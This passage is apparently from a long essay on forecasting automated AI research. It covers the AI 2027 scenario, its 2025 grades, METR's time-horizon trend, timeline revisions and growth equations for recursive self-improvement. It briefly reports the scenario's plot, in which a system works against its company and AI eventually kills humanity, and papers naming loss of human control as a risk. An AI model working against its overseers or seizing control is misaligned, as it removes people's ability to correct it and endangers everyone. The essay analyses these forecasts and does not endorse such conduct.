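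Writers can achieve the same thing by redefining the word, if they keep to the new definition. Hanson uses "singularity" for any overwhelming departure from earlier trends, including the invention of farming, and this definition doesn't include unpredictability. Chen objects to it and compares Hanson to Humpty Dumpty, who made words mean whatever he chose, but Hanson states his meaning clearly. Harillo Pla (2026) uses a definition in which AI becomes uncontrollable. That doesn't imply unpredictability either, since people can predict the path of a hurricane that they can't control.

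Chen grants that machines might still reach superhuman intelligence, and that people can plan for the effects of AI without the concept of a singularity. Whether or not they use that concept, planners have to forecast some of those effects, which requires deciding which present regularities would still hold once machines did most of the inventing.

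## The AI 2027 scenario and forecasts of automated AI research

In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* with Lifland and other colleagues. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research during 2027. The story continues for several years after that takeover, which is roughly where Vinge would have put the point beyond which prediction fails. Planners can compare this very detailed guess with their own guesses about which regularities will survive once machines do most of the inventing. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

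### Trends, estimates and story

Alexander summarised the scenario in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research substantially, so AI passes human level around the middle of the year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

Up to the end of 2026, the AI 2027 scenario mostly extends trends in measured quantities, such as the computing power companies use, the efficiency of their algorithms and AI systems' test scores.

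AI 2027 relies on estimated speed-ups for its forecast of 2027. In the scenario, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI help in early 2026, about four times as fast by March 2027 and about fifty times as fast by September. Nobody had observed speed-ups as large as the last two, so the forecast depends on estimates of how much of a researcher's work AI could do and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow progress. These estimates strongly affect the result, since three months at fifty times the old pace would bring more than twelve years of progress, while three months at five times the old pace would bring fifteen months of progress.

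The rest of AI 2027 is a story in which spies steal a model, a memo leaks and a committee votes. It draws on more than a dozen tabletop exercises, in which hundreds of people acted out parts of such a crisis. The exercises are some evidence of how officials and executives might behave, but weaker evidence of how superhuman machines would, because people played the machines too.

Each added detail makes the whole story less likely. If a story has twenty steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all twenty happen is about 1 per cent. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific hypothesis in detail is valuable even if it is unlikely.

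### Why they wrote past 2026

AI 2027 describes its forecast as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards. From then on, it forecasts that AI will speed up its own development, but says this could easily go slower or faster than the scenario describes. It compares predicting the arrival of superhuman AI to predicting a third world war, except that AI departs even further from past cases. It offers a forecast anyway, for the same reason that armed forces rehearse wars they can't predict.

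This is the weak form of the unpredictability claim, so they don't contradict themselves by continuing. Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that the scenario was the future that seemed most likely to them, but that the real one would probably differ in many ways. Alexander explained that Kokotajlo thought 2027 the most likely single year for the intelligence explosion, although Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. The other authors had later medians, and Alexander suggested reading the story as what happens if progress is faster than in about 80 per cent of the futures they considered.

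The story splits in October 2027, when OpenBrain finds evidence that its newest system is working against it and a committee must decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the company races on, and by mid-2030 AI systems have killed humanity. In the other, it slows down and builds a superintelligence that does what its overseers want, which leaves a small group with enormous power. The authors wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They said the slowdown ending wasn't a recommendation.

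Both endings follow the same trends until late 2027, so those trends can't determine which one happens. That depends on the committee's vote and the machines' goals, which a forecaster would need to know, just as predicting who will win a chess game requires knowing which side the stronger player is on. The two endings aren't necessarily equally likely, and they may not cover all the possibilities.

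### The grades for 2025

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's predictions for its first year with what happened. A grade of 1 meant that a quantity had changed as fast as predicted, and 0.5 meant half as fast. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix faults in real software, would reach 85 per cent by mid-2025, but progress was surprisingly slow.

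*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates that the world was moving at 58 to 66 per cent of the scenario's pace on the headline measures, which the team usually rounds to 65 per cent. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent, but the team considered this a worse indicator.

The grade for how much AI speeds up research shows how hard such scoring is. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, apparently by a member of the team, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a study after the scenario came out suggesting that AI tools could slow programmers down. The team then lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. As a result, its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. The speed-up had grown during the year, but compared with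 that original estimate it seemed hardly to have changed.

Every graded prediction concerns 2025, when people still did the research, so the grades cover only the run-up to the threshold. A perfect score would not have shown that machines can speed up research fifty times, because a forecast can stay accurate after its mechanism stops working, as von Foerster's population curve did for decades. A score of 65 per cent does not refute the later chapters either, because a late takeover could still be as abrupt as the one in the story.

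The team nevertheless used the grade to project the later part of the scenario, in which AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence over the course of 2027. At 65 per cent of that pace, the change would take about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing and staff, the team moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The new starting date is a reasonable extrapolation, but the new length is much more doubtful because it depends on how far machines speed up research once they do all the programming, which no one could have observed in 2025.

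### METR's time horizon

Forecasters of automated research use the trend in METR's time horizon more than any other. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then gives AI systems the same tasks and fits a curve showing how a system's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is one half.

This puts very different systems on one scale. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the original task set ranged from 66 snippets of software work, which take people one to thirty seconds, to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The result depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon is 4 hours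 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent.

The forecast also depends on which years the forecaster fits. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say the horizon doubled about every seven months at first and about every three months since 2024. In April 2026 Kokotajlo estimated a doubling time of four months. If the horizon was five hours in late November 2025, these rates give very different horizons for mid-2028.

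| Doubling time | 50 per cent horizon in mid-2028 | In working time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 110 hours | under three weeks |
| 4 months | about 1,100 hours | just over six months |
| 3 months | about 6,500 hours | more than three years |

Chan and colleagues extrapolate the recent trend more cautiously, to tasks that take several months by mid-2028, and call the extrapolation tentative. The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The older data don't show that the faster trend will last, but anyone who ignored it would have been badly wrong about the past two years.

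In May 2026, METR warned on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The tracker gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours". When a system succeeds at nearly every task in the set, METR has too few failures to estimate the task length at which its chance of success drops to one half. This problem had already begun to appear with Opus 4.5, whose range of uncertainty extended past 20 hours. METR attributed the high upper end to having too few long tasks.

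METR has run out of test tasks, but forecasters can still make predictions about AI systems too capable for its tests to measure. METR could add longer tasks, though this is slow because timing people on a month-long task takes at least a month, and the horizon may double every three or four months. Forecasters may therefore lose their best measurement just when they most want to know whether the trend is bending.

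Longer tasks would not remove the limit at the threshold either, because even a flawless record up to the day machines took over AI research would come entirely from a period when people were doing much of it.

### How the dates moved

In late 2025 the forecasts moved away from 2027. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the team's previous model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before full automation. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* reported the revision as a change of mind, with autonomous programming now expected in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034.

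The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) soon moved the forecasts earlier again for the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo (2026) lists the reasons, which include new METR data and a shorter estimated doubling time. He also lowered his estimate of the 80 per cent horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him so much. At a doubling every four months, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months, so the forecast depends on the chosen horizon as well as on the trend.

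A later update from the AI Futures Project moved the dates slightly earlier again and no longer relied on METR's horizon alone. The team made a much bigger revision in November. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi quotes its new forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher", which could take over AI research completely. The new date is earlier than the previous one for the automated coder, even though the superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone.

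| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The team assumed in its November dates that nobody would deliberately slow development. It also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

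The biggest reason was a METR report of 5 November on Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, the models would have improved only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

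The evidence has serious weaknesses. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR also warned that the index it used covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Staff using the best internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR considered such polls very weak evidence. In Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up research there but says "it's hard to say exactly how much".

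Lifland calculated that if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. This is compatible with February's grade of 65 per cent, which combined many predictions about 2025, because the new comparison concerns a single quantity in late 2026. The same quantity had moved the forecast dates later a year before. The forecasts are very sensitive to how much AI speeds up research, which outsiders can hardly measure.

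The team also misjudged how trends would develop before the threshold. According to thezvi, Kokotajlo had given about a 4 per cent chance to trends accelerating as they did. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi adds that Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster of automated research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Their failure to predict the acceleration is not evidence that it will continue past the threshold. The November evidence also comes from before the threshold, because people at Anthropic still run the research and use AI mainly as an assistant.

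### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Other forecasters model the threshold with equations instead of a story. Chan and colleagues ask what would happen if AI did all AI research while the supply of computing stayed roughly constant. Better software would then act like a larger research staff, which would produce better software. They estimate that OpenAI's computers could already run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI needed no more computing power than today's systems.

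More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because the remaining ideas may be harder to find. If A is the quality of the software, the paper's model is

dA/dt = cA^(1 + λ − β),

where λ measures how much more progress a larger staff makes, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and c is a constant. When λ is larger than β, growth accelerates. Averages from research on past AI progress give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so the power is 1.39.

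Any power above 1 makes growth hyperbolic. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as at the start. They stop there. But the rule has no value much beyond that, since all its doublings together take

4.5 × (1 + 0.76 + 0.76² + …) = 4.5 / 0.24 ≈ 19 months.

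The tenfold speed-up, which they present as a possible result, therefore comes about two months before the model reaches infinity. They acknowledge that the model breaks down in the limit, because some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. They also say that researchers have tested such equations only against growth of a few per cent a year. Like the population curve, the formula must fail before it reaches infinity, and nobody can tell from the formula how much earlier.

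Whether progress would speed up or slow down is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues report the ratio λ/β for three areas of AI research, and in two of them the range of plausible values extends below 1. If β is 1.01 and the ratio is 0.73, the low end of one range, each doubling would take about a fifth longer than the one before, and the model would predict a slowdown instead of an explosion. Shortages of computing power or data, tasks that machines can't yet do and training runs lasting months could also slow progress, and Chan and colleagues find the evidence on these mixed or missing.

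In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more staff or computing. They measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that continued acceleration would require each extra point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that the actual increase since AI coding agents appeared has been 9 per cent per point. Over ten points, that would multiply productivity by about 2.4, compared with the required factor of about 4.

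So by this estimate the feedback was not yet self-sustaining, though they think it is getting stronger. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's later finding about Anthropic doesn't settle whether the feedback is self-sustaining. METR was confident that faster growth in computing had not caused the acceleration, but computing was still growing, and a self-sustaining process would have to speed up without that growth.

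The two papers are compatible, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback while people still do much of the research, and Chan and colleagues consider what happens once people do none of it. But Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean years of progress in months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that capabilities become infinite in finite time, which physical limits would prevent.

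Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could become rapidly better at improving AI without becoming much better at other useful work. The feedback would then be real, but it wouldn't support forecasts about the wider economy. Chan and colleagues describe medical cures, loss of human control and the seizure of power as possible consequences, but don't predict which will happen. They want governments to require AI companies to provide data that could narrow the ranges in their model. They also want governments to prepare in advance, because an explosion would outpace normal policymaking.

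### Slower forecasts

Some forecasters expect later dates. Even thezvi, who agrees with the direction of the team's November revision, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slowed development. According to HotNews.ro, Sam Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI had an internal goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that it might fail completely to reach it.

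Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called *AI 2027* a work of fiction. Its spies and leaked memo are fictional, but that isn't an argument against the trends. A better objection is that the trends measure only part of what matters. A Second Thoughts article points out that many people took METR's original time-horizon study to confirm that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years, although the study provides little evidence about such AI. The article also treats the study as evidence against the fastest forecasts, but the newest model on METR's chart was then Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the article could not account for the later acceleration.

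There is also good reason to expect slow effects outside AI companies. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report*, told the Guardian, as reported by HotNews.ro, that a scenario like *AI 2027* would need AI with many more practical skills for a complicated world. He expects enormous inertia to delay complete social change. Hospitals, courts and factories would need more than a few months to reorganise, even if an AI company's research had sped up.

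Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. These delays give less reason to doubt the dates for automated AI research, which happens mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success. A forecaster can therefore expect, without contradiction, a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and hospitals in 2030 that work much as they do now.
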